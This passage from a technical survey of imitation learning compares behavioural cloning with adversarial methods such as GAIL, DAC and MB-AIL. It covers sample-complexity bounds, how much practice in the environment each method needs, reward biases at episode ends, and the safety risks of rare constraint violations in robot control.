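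A clone has data for every situation except the right side at the first step, where it picks an action at random. The robot starts on the right in half of all runs and falls into the pit in half of those. It therefore loses both points in a quarter of runs, which gives a gap of 0.5.

The AIL learner instead compares how often it visits each state-action pair with how often the demonstrations do, and adds up the absolute differences. Let $\beta$ be its probability of taking the expert's action on the right side at the first step. The differences at that step add up to 1 for any $\beta$, because no demonstration starts on the right and both actions there look equally wrong. The second step is more informative. The robot is in the pit with probability $0.5(1-\beta)$, where the demonstrations never are, and on each side with probability $0.25(1+\beta)$ instead of 0.5. The total is

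$$1+0.5(1-\beta)+2\times 0.25(1-\beta)=2-\beta,$$

which is smallest at $\beta=1$. The learner takes the expert's action in a situation that no demonstration covers, and its gap is 0.

Xu and colleagues extend this argument to runs of any length by working backwards from the last step. AIL recovers the expert's action in every good state at every step except the last, where a mistake can't show up in a later state. The gap is therefore at most 1, however long the run is, and it shrinks further with more demonstrations.

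They also simulated a task of this kind with 20 states, one of them bad. With one demonstration of 1,000 steps, cloning lost about 999 of the 1,000 available points and AIL lost 0.71. One demonstration shows only one state per time step, so it gives a very poor estimate of how often the expert visits the other 18 good ones, with an error of 1,895 out of a possible 2,000. AIL evidently needed to learn only that the expert never ends up in the bad state, not where the expert usually goes.

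This correction depends on mistakes having lasting consequences. A robot that brushes against a hazard and then continues as before leaves much less evidence in later states than one that falls into a pit. The learner in the theorem can also calculate where a wrong action leads, whereas GAIL has to learn this by acting in the environment.

### When matching makes things worse

The same paper describes an opposite class of tasks, in which actions have no effect on later states. Suppose the robot stays on the side where it starts, whatever it does, and earns a reward of 1 only at steps where it takes the expert's action. Of the ten available demonstrations, four happen to start on the left and six on the right. The robot's own starts are split evenly between the two sides.

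If the robot always takes the expert's action, its frequencies are 0.5 on the left and 0.5 on the right, against 0.4 and 0.6 in the data, a total difference of 0.2. If it instead takes the wrong action on the left one time in five, its frequencies are 0.4 for the correct action on the left, 0.1 for the wrong one, and 0.5 for the correct action on the right, and the total difference is still 0.2. AIL therefore scores the two policies equally, although the second loses 0.1 points per step, or 100 over a run of 1,000 steps.

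Four demonstrations show exactly what to do on the left, and a policy trained by behavioral cloning would copy them. Adversarial imitation learning can still fail because it tries to match how often things happen in the data, including chance patterns such as a shortage of starts on the left.

Xu and colleagues prove that the gap can grow in proportion to the horizon on such tasks if AIL chooses at random among equally good matches. They expect this failure to be rare in practice because few real tasks have states that are completely cut off from one another. They seem right about that extreme case, but mistakes that only slightly affect later states are more common, and Reacher may be an example. An arm that moves clumsily can still reach its target, so the error is hard to detect from later states. Ho and Ermon did not test this explanation, but it fits the result.

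### The bounds on one scale

Papers normalise rewards in different ways, which makes their bounds look more different than they are. Here, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, $|S|$ is the number of states, $N$ is the number of demonstrations and $T$ is the horizon, which most of these papers write as $H$. The expert is deterministic, meaning that the state and time step determine its action. The bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.

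Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) derived the bound for cloning in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. A clone that copies every recorded action can go wrong only in a state that no demonstration visited at that time step. The expected probability of reaching such a state is at most about $|S|/N$ per step. Substituting this for the error rate $\epsilon$ in Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound gives a gap of about $|S|T^2/N$.

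They also proved that no method using only the demonstrations can beat this rate in the worst case. In their hardest task, most runs pass through one common state, and each of the other good states appears with probability $1/(N+1)$. Any one of these rare states has about a 37% chance of being absent from all $N$ demonstrations at a given step. One wrong action there leads to a bad state with no exit. Querying the expert during practice, as in DAgger, does not improve the worst case. This does not contradict DAgger's better bound, because that bound helps only if the expert can recover from a wrong action.

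AIL can do better than the bound because it learns about transitions through practice. Xu and colleagues prove that AIL loses at most one point on certain tasks, including the one that is hardest for cloning.

For AIL on an arbitrary task, the guarantee depends on how accurately $N$ samples estimate the expert's visits to each state. The error at each step is about $\sqrt{|S|/N}$, so the gap over a run of $T$ steps is at most about $T\sqrt{|S|/N}$. The tasks with disconnected states show that this bound is tight for the total variation version of AIL.

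MIMIC-MD, an algorithm that Rajaraman and colleagues designed for cases where the transition probabilities are known, combines the two approaches. It splits the demonstrations in half and copies the expert exactly in every state that the first half covers. It uses the second half to match the expert's visits, but only in runs that have left the covered states. For the robot that cannot change sides, it would therefore copy the expert's action on the left, even if another action would match the expert's visits more closely.

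The saving comes from having less to estimate. Runs that leave the covered states have a total probability of only about $|S|T/N$. Estimating how such a small probability spreads over $|S|$ states gives an error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{N}\cdot\frac{|S|T}{N}}=\frac{|S|\sqrt{T}}{N}$$

per step, or $|S|T^{3/2}/N$ over the run. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, showed that the exponent of 3/2 can't be improved in general once there are three or more states, even for a learner that knows every transition probability.

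The next table applies these formulas to a task with 20 states and 1,000 steps, where the largest possible gap is 1,000. The last column covers tasks where a wrong action puts the learner in a bad state permanently.

| Target gap | Cloning, worst case | MIMIC-MD | AIL, worst case | AIL, inescapable bad states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 million | 63,000 | 200,000 | 1 |
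| 1 | 20 million | 630,000 | 20 million | 1 |
| 0.1 | 200 million | 6.3 million | 2 billion | 2,000 |

(In the first row, MIMIC-MD gets its figure from a second bound, which equals AIL's and is the better one when data are scarce.)

AIL's worst-case advantage over cloning depends on how small a gap is acceptable. Halving the gap takes twice as many demonstrations for cloning and four times as many for AIL, so both need the same number at a gap of 1, and cloning needs fewer for smaller gaps. Cloning does better on the disconnected tasks, where a clone errs only if the robot starts in a state that no demonstration covers, so its gap is about $T|S|/N$. Around 2,000 demonstrations are enough for a gap of 10 on these tasks, compared with 200,000 for AIL.

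All these bounds count whole runs, although each run contains 1,000 recorded actions. Neighbouring states in a run depend on one another, so 1,000 steps from one run are usually worth less than single steps from 1,000 runs. Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, gives a guarantee in steps instead, with an explicit penalty for this dependence. His learner gets a fixed reward of 1 for any state-action pair in the recordings and 0 for everything else. To stay within $\eta$ of the expert's average reward per step with probability $1-\delta$, it needs

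$$\max\{800|S|,\;450\log(2/\delta)\}\;\frac{\tau^3}{\eta^2}$$

recorded steps, where $\tau$ is the expert's mixing time, roughly the number of steps until its position no longer depends on where it started. With 20 states, a 1% shortfall and the smallest possible mixing time of one step, this comes to 160 million steps, equivalent to 160,000 runs of 1,000. A mixing time of ten steps multiplies the requirement by 1,000. The method also fails if the expert acts randomly, because a fixed reward always has a deterministic policy among its best solutions.

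### Can cloning do better than its bound?

The quadratic bound allows the expert to follow a different rule at every time step. In that case, a demonstration of what to do beside a hazard at step 10 doesn't help the robot learn what to do there at step 500. In most real policies, a single neural network handles every step, so each recorded action helps train it for all of them.

This is the main opening that Foster and colleagues exploit in their defence of cloning with log loss, which chooses the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. They bound the gap by

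$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration. The expert has to be deterministic and has to be one of those policies.

For the task with 20 states, assume two actions per state. If the policy may change at every step, $\log|\Pi|$ is proportional to $|S|T$. Since $R=T$, the bound is again quadratic in the horizon, in agreement with Rajaraman and colleagues. If the policy is the same at every step, $\log|\Pi|$ is only $20\log 2$, or about 14. A gap of 10 then takes about 1,400 demonstrations if constants are ignored, or 14,000 with the constants included and 95% confidence. Both figures are far below 2 million. They are also below AIL's 200,000, but that comparison is somewhat unfair because the AIL bound is for policies that can change at every step.

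The proof avoids compounding error by counting bad runs instead of bad steps. A run is bad if the clone and the expert would choose different actions at any step. Until their first disagreement they pass through the same states, so the probability of a bad run is the same whether the clone or the expert chooses the actions. An error rate measured on the expert's runs therefore also applies to the clone's runs, without an extra factor of $T$. A bad run can reduce the return by at most $R$.

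Foster and colleagues give a lower bound that also applies to AIL and DAgger. On some tasks with two states and two actions, every method has a gap of at least a constant times $T/N$, even with practice and expert queries, and even if mistakes are easy to correct. So on some tasks, practice cannot remove the dependence on the horizon.

The bound is consistent with the Hopper experiment, where cloning's gap grew sharply as runs got longer, because with one demonstration the bound is larger than $R$ and so allows any result. It describes how the gap shrinks once there is enough data, but it is a poor guide to how much is enough. A network of the size that Ho and Ermon used on Hopper has roughly 11,600 weights. At 32 bits per weight, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 257,000, and guaranteeing a gap of 5% would take about 40 million demonstrations, whereas their cloned policy got that close with 25.

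The assumption that the expert is among the candidate policies matters even when it is only slightly wrong. If the best available policy disagrees with the expert on one step in 100,000, the worst-case loss over 1,000 steps is about 10 points, and no amount of data removes it. A longer horizon can also make the expert harder to represent. In one of the tests by Foster and colleagues, a model had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order, and its gap did grow with the length of the sequence. They attribute this to the more complex network that longer sequences require.

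The argument about bad runs depends on the clone choosing exactly the same action as the expert, which is a reasonable aim when choosing among four buttons but not when setting a steering angle. It is therefore consistent with the exponential growth in error that Simchowitz and colleagues proved for continuous actions.

### Experts who do not always do the same thing

A random expert can make the data requirement much larger. Foster and colleagues show that the leading term of the gap then becomes

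$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{N}},$$

so halving the gap takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's own choices change its expected return. For each step, it takes the difference between the value of the action chosen and the average value of the expert's actions in that state, squares it, and adds up the results.

Under this definition, variation in the expert's choices increases $\sigma^2$ only when it affects the expected return. Passing a hazard sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right adds nothing if both routes are equally good, but sometimes taking a much worse route adds a lot. Suppose the total reward ranges up to 1,000, the target gap is 10 and the policy class is as small as before. In the worst case, $\sigma$ is 1,000 and this term alone requires about 140,000 demonstrations. If no single choice changes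 the expected return by more than one point, $\sigma^2$ is at most 1,000 and the term requires only about 140, which is less than the roughly 1,400 required for a deterministic expert.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove a rate close to $1/N$ for random experts too. This is compatible with Foster and colleagues' result because it is an average over all the datasets that the expert might have produced. In some of these, the learner happens to copy more of the expert's good choices than its bad ones and outscores the expert, which offsets the datasets where the opposite happens. There is no such offset within a single dataset, and Foster and colleagues show that on the worst tasks the gap is at least a constant times $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ with a probability of at least one in eight.

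*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* proves a lower bound of the same form for learners that can also interact with the environment. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations they need still grows with $\sigma^2$ divided by the square of the gap. The paper's algorithm, MB-AIL, can reduce the other factor, because its requirement depends on the number of candidate rewards rather than the number of candidate policies. This is an advantage when the goal is simple but the behaviour is complicated, as with "reach the goal and stay off the hazards".

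### Human demonstrations and camera images

Ho and Ermon used trained networks as experts, as did Foster and colleagues in their control experiments. Foster and colleagues also removed the randomness from their walker's actions and gave the learner the same network architecture as its expert, which guaranteed that the learner could represent the expert's policy. Human experts vary from run to run and may react to things the recording leaves out, so there is no such guarantee when learning from them.

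Variety in the demonstrations causes problems even if every demonstration is good. If the demonstrations pass a hazard on both sides, a cloned policy that predicts one average action will steer straight at it. More demonstrations make the estimate of that average more precise but don't move it away from the hazard. A policy that can represent the two choices separately fixes this, and $\sigma^2$ describes the harm from variety only for such a policy.

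A bound proportional to the number of states is useless for camera images, because almost every image is new. Even the coarse grid used earlier for the robot's position, heading and speed has 3.6 million states, for which the cloning bound at a gap of 10 gives 360 billion demonstrations. In practice, the number needed depends on how well a network generalises between similar images, which the bounds above do not measure. If the images also leave out something the expert could see, the expert may no longer be among the candidate policies, and part of the gap will remain at any dataset size.

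GAIL matched its Hopper expert with four demonstrations, but in the human-driven version of the robot task, the adversarial imitator of Papadopoulos and Vouros earned only 63% of the humans' average return with 40 keyboard demonstrations. The human drivers are only one possible reason for the difference, because the robot task also moves the hazards and goals around, which requires more generalisation. Still, the number of demonstrations needed from a trained network on a fixed task is a poor basis for estimating how many a person would have to record.

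Cloning therefore needs large datasets on long tasks where mistakes are permanent and the demonstrations miss some of the states. AIL can manage with small datasets on many of these tasks, provided that the learner can practise. If the expert is inconsistent in ways that affect the return, every method may need many demonstrations, and more as the target gap between the learner's return and the expert's shrinks. A larger dataset will not solve the problem if the policy cannot represent what the expert does or cannot observe what the expert saw.

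## How much practice in the environment is needed

GAIL needs few demonstrations because it practises a great deal in the environment. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that it takes up to 25 million steps on the MuJoCo control tasks. A robot taking 20 actions a second would have to drive continuously for about two weeks to collect that many. Ho and Ermon had already found that GAIL needs about as much practice as training the expert from rewards.

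### Where the practice goes

GAIL uses much of its practice in the environment for estimates that soon become outdated. It discards each round's runs once the policy changes, because they came from the old policy. Methods that learn only from the current policy's runs are *on-policy*.

The learned reward also changes with every discriminator update, so the learner has to re-estimate the long-term reward of its actions each time. An ordinary reinforcement learner has a fixed reward and can keep refining the same estimate.

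GAIL also explores at random to find which actions bring the states it visits closer to the expert's, whereas DAgger can query the expert. Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up learning significantly. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* and found very little gain on most tasks. The cloned policy started well but quickly got worse, because the networks that scored its actions were still random.

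### Reusing old runs

Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) keeps its past steps in a replay buffer and trains both the discriminator and the policy on random samples from it. It recomputes the reward for each sampled step with the latest discriminator, so the rewards are never outdated. Learning from earlier policies' runs is called *off-policy* learning.

The drawback is that the discriminator now compares the expert with a mixture of past policies. Suppose the expert passes close to hazards 10% of the time. The learner used to do so 30% of the time and now does so 10% of the time, but the average over the buffer is still 20%. The ideal $D$ for the current policy is 0.5, but the buffer gives $0.2/0.3\approx0.67$, so training keeps pushing the learner away from something it already does as often as the expert. In principle, weighting each old step by how likely the current policy is to produce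 it corrects the error. Those weights are hard to estimate and can make training noisy, so Kostrikov and colleagues left them out and found the algorithm still worked well.

DAC needed about a tenth as much practice as GAIL on average, and it beat GAIL on all the MuJoCo tasks tested when every method had one million steps. A much larger ablation supports this. Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks while varying over 50 design choices, and all three off-policy algorithms needed much less practice than the nearly on-policy PPO. In most tasks, never deleting anything from the replay buffer worked best.

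*Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Chen, Giammarino and colleagues, 2024) later proved that this kind of reuse can converge. Its algorithm updates the reward using runs from only the most recent policies, without weighting them. It keeps each policy update small enough that those policies visit nearly the same states as the current one, but large enough for the learner to improve. The algorithm then converges if the number of reused policies grows more slowly than $\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of rounds. Within that limit, the benefit of having more data outweighs the error from using old data.

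Over a million rounds, $\sqrt{K}$ is 1,000, a thousandth of the history, so the proof does not cover a buffer that keeps everything. It also assumes unlimited demonstrations and, in its main version, a finite number of states and actions. Nor do its bounds show how much practice to budget for. For the earlier task with 20 states, 1,000 steps and a target gap of 10, and with two actions per state, the bound on the policy updates alone is about 8 trillion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Off-policy training is well established in practice, but the theory explains only a version with limited reuse of past data.

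### How a run ends

DAC also corrects GAIL's bias towards putting off the end of a run, which comes from a reward, $-\log D$, that is always positive.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which a robot has to drive from A to B and then from B to the goal. The expert does exactly that, while the learner goes back from B to A once before finishing. The ideal discriminator gives a reward of 0.69 for each move from A to B, 1.10 for reaching the goal, and 0 for going back, which the expert never does. At $\gamma=0.99$, the total discounted reward is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour, even though the detour's only wrong move earns nothing.

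DAC treats a finished run as if it stayed in a special end state forever, and lets the discriminator learn a reward for that state from both the expert's and the learner's runs. If the two match, $D$ is 0.5 there as well. The robot then earns 0.69 per step before and after the end, so finishing early doesn't reduce its total reward. In a simulated task with 600 human recordings, a robot arm learned quickly with this correction but failed completely without it, even though speed was part of the task.

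On tasks where a fall ends the run, the same bias makes imitation look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues gave a learner on Hopper an untrained discriminator that always returned 0.5. The learner reached about a third of the expert's score without using any demonstrations, because a constant positive reward favors staying upright. Orsini and colleagues found that the always-positive reward did much better than the alternatives on tasks with runs of varying length, and that the correction removed this advantage. Some of GAIL's early success on Hopper and Walker may therefore have come from rewarding the learner for not falling.

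A reward that is always negative, such as $\log(1-D)$, creates the opposite problem. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2022), in *Lipschitzness is all you need to tame off-policy generative adversarial imitation learning*, point out that a learner can then reduce its total penalty by failing early. If contact with a hazard ends the run, driving into one is the quickest way to stop the penalties. AIRL's reward can take either sign, but it is mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner from the expert, and Kostrikov and colleagues report that its learners often end runs early. Leaving out the correction for endings is now hard to justify. Orsini and colleagues call it crucial when runs vary in length, and Blondé and colleagues use it in all their experiments.

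### Keeping the discriminator smooth

Reusing old runs makes training less stable. GAIL adds up the costs over a whole run, which averages out occasional errors in the discriminator. DAC instead trains a second network, the critic, to predict the total future reward, partly using the critic's own predictions for the next state. If the discriminator has memorised the recorded pairs, the reward has narrow peaks around them. Those peaks can spread to the critic's predictions for other states, and the policy then learns actions that lead towards them.

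The usual remedy limits how sharply the discriminator can vary. A gradient penalty adds

$$w\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\lVert\nabla D(s,a)\rVert-k)^2\big]$$

to the discriminator's training loss, where $\nabla D$ is the slope of its output with respect to the state and action, $k$ is a target slope and $w$ is the weight of the penalty. Blondé and colleagues found that their off-policy learners barely collected any reward without it, except on the easiest task, and came close to the expert with it. On-policy GAIL could do well without the penalty, which fits the explanation that errors spread through the critic.

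Blondé and colleagues concluded that the gradient penalty is necessary off-policy, at least in their computational setting. Orsini and colleagues nevertheless got excellent results on four of the same tasks with no explicit limit on the discriminator, by tuning everything else. The best learning rate for an unrestricted discriminator was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, and they suspect that learning this slowly has a similar effect to a penalty. Standard techniques such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did about as well as the gradient penalty. Blondé and colleagues reply that these techniques also smooth the discriminator, though less directly. The two studies suggest that an off-policy discriminator needs some kind of restraint, but that the choice of restraint matters less than the tuning.

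Restraint mattered more on the harder tasks and with human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues had human data for only two tasks, opening a door and using a hammer, but the best reward function also differed on those. They warn that demonstrations from trained networks do not represent human ones well, so savings measured with network experts may not hold with human demonstrators. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021), which automatically tuned a range of algorithms in a single setup, recommends considering non-adversarial methods first.

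### Learning a model of the environment

Ho and Ermon expected methods with a model of the environment to need less practice, because a learner can try out actions in the model. MB-AIL, the algorithm in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, builds such a model while it learns the reward. Each round has four steps.

1. The current policy drives for one run, and the algorithm adds the run to all the earlier ones.
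2. The algorithm chooses a reward under which the demonstrations score higher than the learner's runs. It takes every earlier round into account, so that over time its choices do nearly as well as the best single reward in hindsight.
3. It keeps every candidate model of the environment that explains the recorded transitions almost as well as the best one.
4. It searches for the policy and candidate model that together predict the highest total reward, and uses that policy in the next round.

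The last step is *optimistic exploration*. If the optimistic prediction is right, the policy is already good. If it is wrong, the next run provides evidence against the model that produced it, and the algorithm can eventually rule that model out. The learner therefore practises where its uncertainty could affect the choice of policy, rather than at random.

Scale rewards so that no run can earn more than 1 in total, and let $g$ be the target gap. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, MB-AIL needs about

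$$K=\frac{1+\sigma^2\big(d\log|\mathcal{P}|+\log|\mathcal{R}|\big)}{g^2}+\frac{d\log|\mathcal{P}|+\log|\mathcal{R}|}{g}$$

practice runs. $|\mathcal{P}|$ and $|\mathcal{R}|$ are the numbers of candidate models and rewards, and the true ones must be among them. The *eluder dimension* $d$ measures, roughly, how often a model can fit everything seen so far and still be wrong about the next transition. $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance in total reward that any policy under consideration could have from run to run. The number of steps in a run enters only through logarithms.

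The variance matters because when outcomes are partly random, as when the robot's wheels slip, it takes many runs to tell a bad policy from an unlucky one. If the environment and the policies are deterministic, $\sigma^2$ is zero and one run shows exactly what a policy does. With a gap of 0.01, the formula multiplies the complexity term, $d\log|\mathcal{P}|+\log|\mathcal{R}|$, by 2,600 at the largest possible variance, 0.25, and by 100 at zero variance. Both cases need a further $1/g^2$, or 10,000, runs because the reward-learning step converges slowly.

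The paper also proves that on some tasks every method needs at least about

$$K=\frac{\sigma^2(\log|\mathcal{P}|)^2\,e^{-N}}{g^2}$$

runs, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations. MB-AIL comes close to this limit when $N$ is very small, which is the basis for calling it near-optimal. But the factor $e^{-N}$ shrinks extremely fast, and ten demonstrations already divide the limit by about 22,000. The same theorem requires at least about $\sigma^2/g^2$ demonstrations, or 2,500 in the example above, and by then the limit on practice is practically zero. The result therefore proves little about how much practice is unavoidable once a learner has a reasonable number of demonstrations.

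The experiments are more persuasive. They used 64 demonstrations per task and compared MB-AIL with OPT-AIL, an earlier optimistic method without a learned model. Scores are percentages of the expert's return, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL | Steps, OPT-AIL | Steps, MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 79 | 89 | 95 | 96 | 210,000 | 60,000 |
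| Walker2d | 58 | 81 | 91 | 90 | 320,000 | 120,000 |
| Humanoid | 6 | 27 | 34 | 99 | 220,000 | 90,000 |

At 20 actions a second, 60,000 steps take 50 minutes. Each method's step count is the point at which it reached its own best performance, so the humanoid comparison is between a near-perfect policy and one that earned a third of the expert's return. The neural-network version of MB-AIL simplifies the theory by training seven models, simulating a run in each, and learning from the run with the highest predicted reward. It still uses a replay buffer and a gradient penalty, so MB-AIL adds to the earlier remedies more than it replaces them.

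A separate test on a 9-by-9 grid varied the chance that a move went in the intended direction from 45% to 75%. The online learner did better as moves became more reliable, as the theory predicts. But the clone also did better, and the online learner was a simpler algorithm than MB-AIL, so the test only weakly supports the bound.

### What practice costs in safety

A step that ends in a collision counts the same toward interaction complexity as any other step. On real hardware, whether a step ends in a collision matters, and Blondé and colleagues mention expensive equipment and people nearby as safety concerns.

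Some of those collisions are part of how AIL learns. The human demonstrations of the robot task contain no contact with hazards, so the discriminator can get examples of contact only from the learner's own runs. The learner turns late and so discovers that this leads to unfamiliar positions. Starting from a cautious clone may not help for long, because the cloned policies in the experiments by Orsini and colleagues got worse quickly.

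Less practice leaves less time for accidents. At 1,000 steps per run, 25 million steps are 25,000 runs and 60,000 steps are 60 runs. If one run in ten hit a hazard, there would be 2,500 collisions in the first case and six in the second. But the collision rate may not be the same in both cases. An optimistic learner tries an untested route between two hazards if one plausible model predicts a high reward beyond them, and MB-AIL's objective doesn't penalize contact more than any other departure from the expert. The proof also applies to a policy drawn at random from all the rounds, so even with a small average gap, the deployed policy could come from an early round, before the robot had learned to avoid anything.

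The usual solution is to practise in a simulator, as in all the MuJoCo experiments. The robot then learns to be safe under the simulator's physics. Suppose it drives at one metre per second and the simulated brakes slow it by 2 m/s², so it stops in 25 cm. If the real floor has 20% less grip, it needs 31 cm. A policy that learned to stop 5 cm short of a hazard would hit it.

Even tiny simulator errors can matter when violations are rare. If the simulator's next-state probabilities are off by at most $\delta$ in total variation distance at each step, the probability of any event in a run of $T$ steps can be off by up to $T\delta$. With an error of one in 100,000 per step, that is 1% over 1,000 steps. A policy with no violations in a million simulated runs could still have them in up to 1% of real runs. Improving the simulator can lower that figure, but running more simulated tests cannot.

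If the demonstrations in AIL come from a real robot but the learner trains in simulation, the discriminator may learn to recognise the simulator, for example by how the wheels grip, and then penalise the learner for differences it cannot remove. Engineers often vary friction, mass and sensor noise during simulated training so that the policy doesn't depend on one setting. This helps only if the real conditions fall within the ranges they chose. Finishing the training on the real robot corrects the remaining errors but brings back the risk of collisions, though methods such as barrier functions can reduce that risk.

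A learned model like MB-AIL's avoids some of this because it comes from the robot's own runs, but it is reliable only where the robot has driven. To predict a collision well, it needs data from collisions or near misses. In another test on the grid, the researchers replaced the outcomes of some moves with wrong ones during learning. The learner still did well when few states were affected and got worse as more were. The test measured only reward, and a model that is wrong about a few rarely visited states could score just as well even if one of them were a hazard.

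## What matching the expert's behaviour implies about rare violations

The imitation gap measures only reward, but AIL trains the learner to closely match the expert's occupancy measure, which includes any time spent breaking a constraint. A close match therefore limits violations, but the limit is too loose to help much with rare ones.

### From a match to a limit on violations

Let $B$ be the set of state-action pairs that break the constraint, such as every pair in which the robot touches a hazard. Rescale both occupancy measures to sum to one, and let $d_{TV}$ be the total variation distance between them. By definition, no event can differ in probability by more than $d_{TV}$, so the learner's share of time in $B$ exceeds the expert's by at most that much. If the expert never violates the constraint, its share is zero. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ turns the learner's share back into a count:

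$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{(s_t,a_t)\in B\}\Big]\;\le\;\frac{d_{TV}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the learner's expected number of violations per run, with later ones discounted. If the expert sometimes violates the constraint, its own discounted count is added to the right side. The bound is tight, because a learner that departs from the expert only by violating the constraint reaches it exactly.

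At $\gamma=0.99$, a distance of 0.001 allows 0.1 discounted violations per run. Discounting gives little weight to late violations, so the undiscounted number can be much higher. For runs of a fixed length $T$, it is simpler to drop the discount and compare the average share of steps that the learner and the expert spend in each state-action pair. The expected number of violations per run is then at most $T d_{TV}$, and so is the share of runs with a violation. With 1,000 steps and a distance of 0.001, this limit is 1, so every run could contain a violation.

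Suppose the robot earns one point per step for 1,000 steps, and at each step has an independent 0.1% chance of violating the constraint and losing that step's point. On average, it keeps 99.9% of its return. Its chance of finishing a run without a violation is $0.999^{1000}\approx0.37$, so it violates the constraint in about 63% of runs. If the chance per step is one in a million, the robot loses an average of one millionth of its return, but about 0.1% of runs still contain a violation. A fleet of 1,000 such robots, each making one run a day, would have about one violation a day.

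Measurements of return can easily miss either robot. A 0.1% gap on a return of 3,000 points is only 3 points, while the standard deviation over five experiments was 36 points when *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* measured AIL's gap on Hopper with one demonstration.

Matching the expert's behaviour can guarantee a violation rate of 0.1% on its own only if the distance between the learner's behaviour and the expert's is at most one millionth. In the worst case for AIL, the error at each step is about $\sqrt{|S|/N}$ with $|S|$ states and $N$ demonstrations, so a task with 20 states would need about 20 trillion demonstrations.

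The distance also doesn't measure how violations are spread over runs. A learner that spends a thousandth of its time in contact with hazards might touch one briefly in most runs, or it might stay in contact with them for all 1,000 steps of one run in 1,000. The distance from the expert can be 0.001 in both cases, but the violation rate is 63% for the independent touches above and 0.1% when all the contact is in one run.

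Comparing whole runs avoids this problem. If the total variation distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over runs is 0.001, then at most 0.1% of the learner's runs contain a violation. But AIL compares state-action pairs, which is a weaker test. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) proves for a broad family of divergences that the divergence between average state-action distributions is never larger than the divergence between distributions over whole runs.

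Behavioural cloning does come with a guarantee on whole runs. Foster and colleagues proved that cloning with log loss brings the squared Hellinger distance,

$$\sum_{\tau}\Big(\sqrt{P_\pi(\tau)}-\sqrt{P_E(\tau)}\Big)^2,$$

down to at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$ with probability $1-\delta$, provided that the expert is one of the candidate policies. Here $P_\pi(\tau)$ and $P_E(\tau)$ are the probabilities that the learner and the expert produce the run $\tau$. For a run that the expert never produces, the term in the sum is simply $P_\pi(\tau)$, so the bound also caps the violation rate.

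With 20 states, two actions and the same policy at every step, guaranteeing a violation rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 34,000 demonstrations, and guaranteeing a rate below one in a million takes 34 million. For a network with 11,600 weights, even the 0.1% guarantee takes about 500 million. These guarantees limit the rate of unsafe runs, which matching state-action pairs doesn't directly do, but few projects could collect enough demonstrations to get them.

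### What each divergence charges for a rare violation

An AIL method avoids violations only to the extent that its objective penalises them. Suppose the learner copies the expert perfectly except that it moves a small probability $\delta$ to places where the expert never goes. Its occupancy measure is then a mixture of the expert's, with weight $1-\delta$, and a distribution over those places, with weight $\delta$. The size of the penalty depends on which divergence the objective uses.

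| Divergence | Method | Penalty | Penalty at $\delta=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | AIL with total variation | $\delta$ | 0.001 |
| Jensen-Shannon | GAIL | about $0.69\,\delta$ | 0.00069 |
| Kullback-Leibler, expert to learner | Behavioural cloning | about $\delta$ | 0.001 |
| Kullback-Leibler, learner to expert | AIRL | infinite | infinite |

*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) pairs the methods with Kullback-Leibler divergences in the way used here. For behavioural cloning, the figure applies most directly to whole runs, where $\delta$ is the share of runs that the expert would never produce.

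GAIL's figure comes from its discriminator. In places that only the learner visits, the ideal $D$ is 1 and the cost $\log D$ is 0. Where the two match, the cost is −0.69. Each step in forbidden territory therefore costs 0.69 more than an ordinary one. (The textbook definition of the divergence would halve this figure.)

The expert-to-learner divergence averages only over the expert's behaviour, so it leaves out the forbidden places, which the expert never visits. It equals $-\log(1-\delta)$, which reflects only that the learner does everything else slightly less often.

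None of the finite penalties depends on how much harm a violation causes, so brushing a foam bollard and running over a person receive the same penalty if they are equally frequent. Both penalties are also small compared with those for ordinary differences in style. In the earlier example with three behaviours, cutting close to hazards too often gave a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.105, about 150 times the penalty for spending a thousandth of all steps in collisions. Training can therefore make good progress on its objective while collisions remain as frequent as before, or even become more frequent.

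Ke and colleagues show how this can make a violation the best choice. Their expert avoids a tree by steering left half the time and right half the time. The learner's policy is a bell curve around a single steering angle, so it can't cover both routes without also covering the angles between them. The expert-to-learner divergence is infinite if the learner leaves out either route, but it doesn't explicitly penalise steering between them, so the policy that minimises it often hits the tree. The learner-to-expert divergence allows the learner to leave out a route but heavily penalises anything the expert would not do, so the learner settles on one side.

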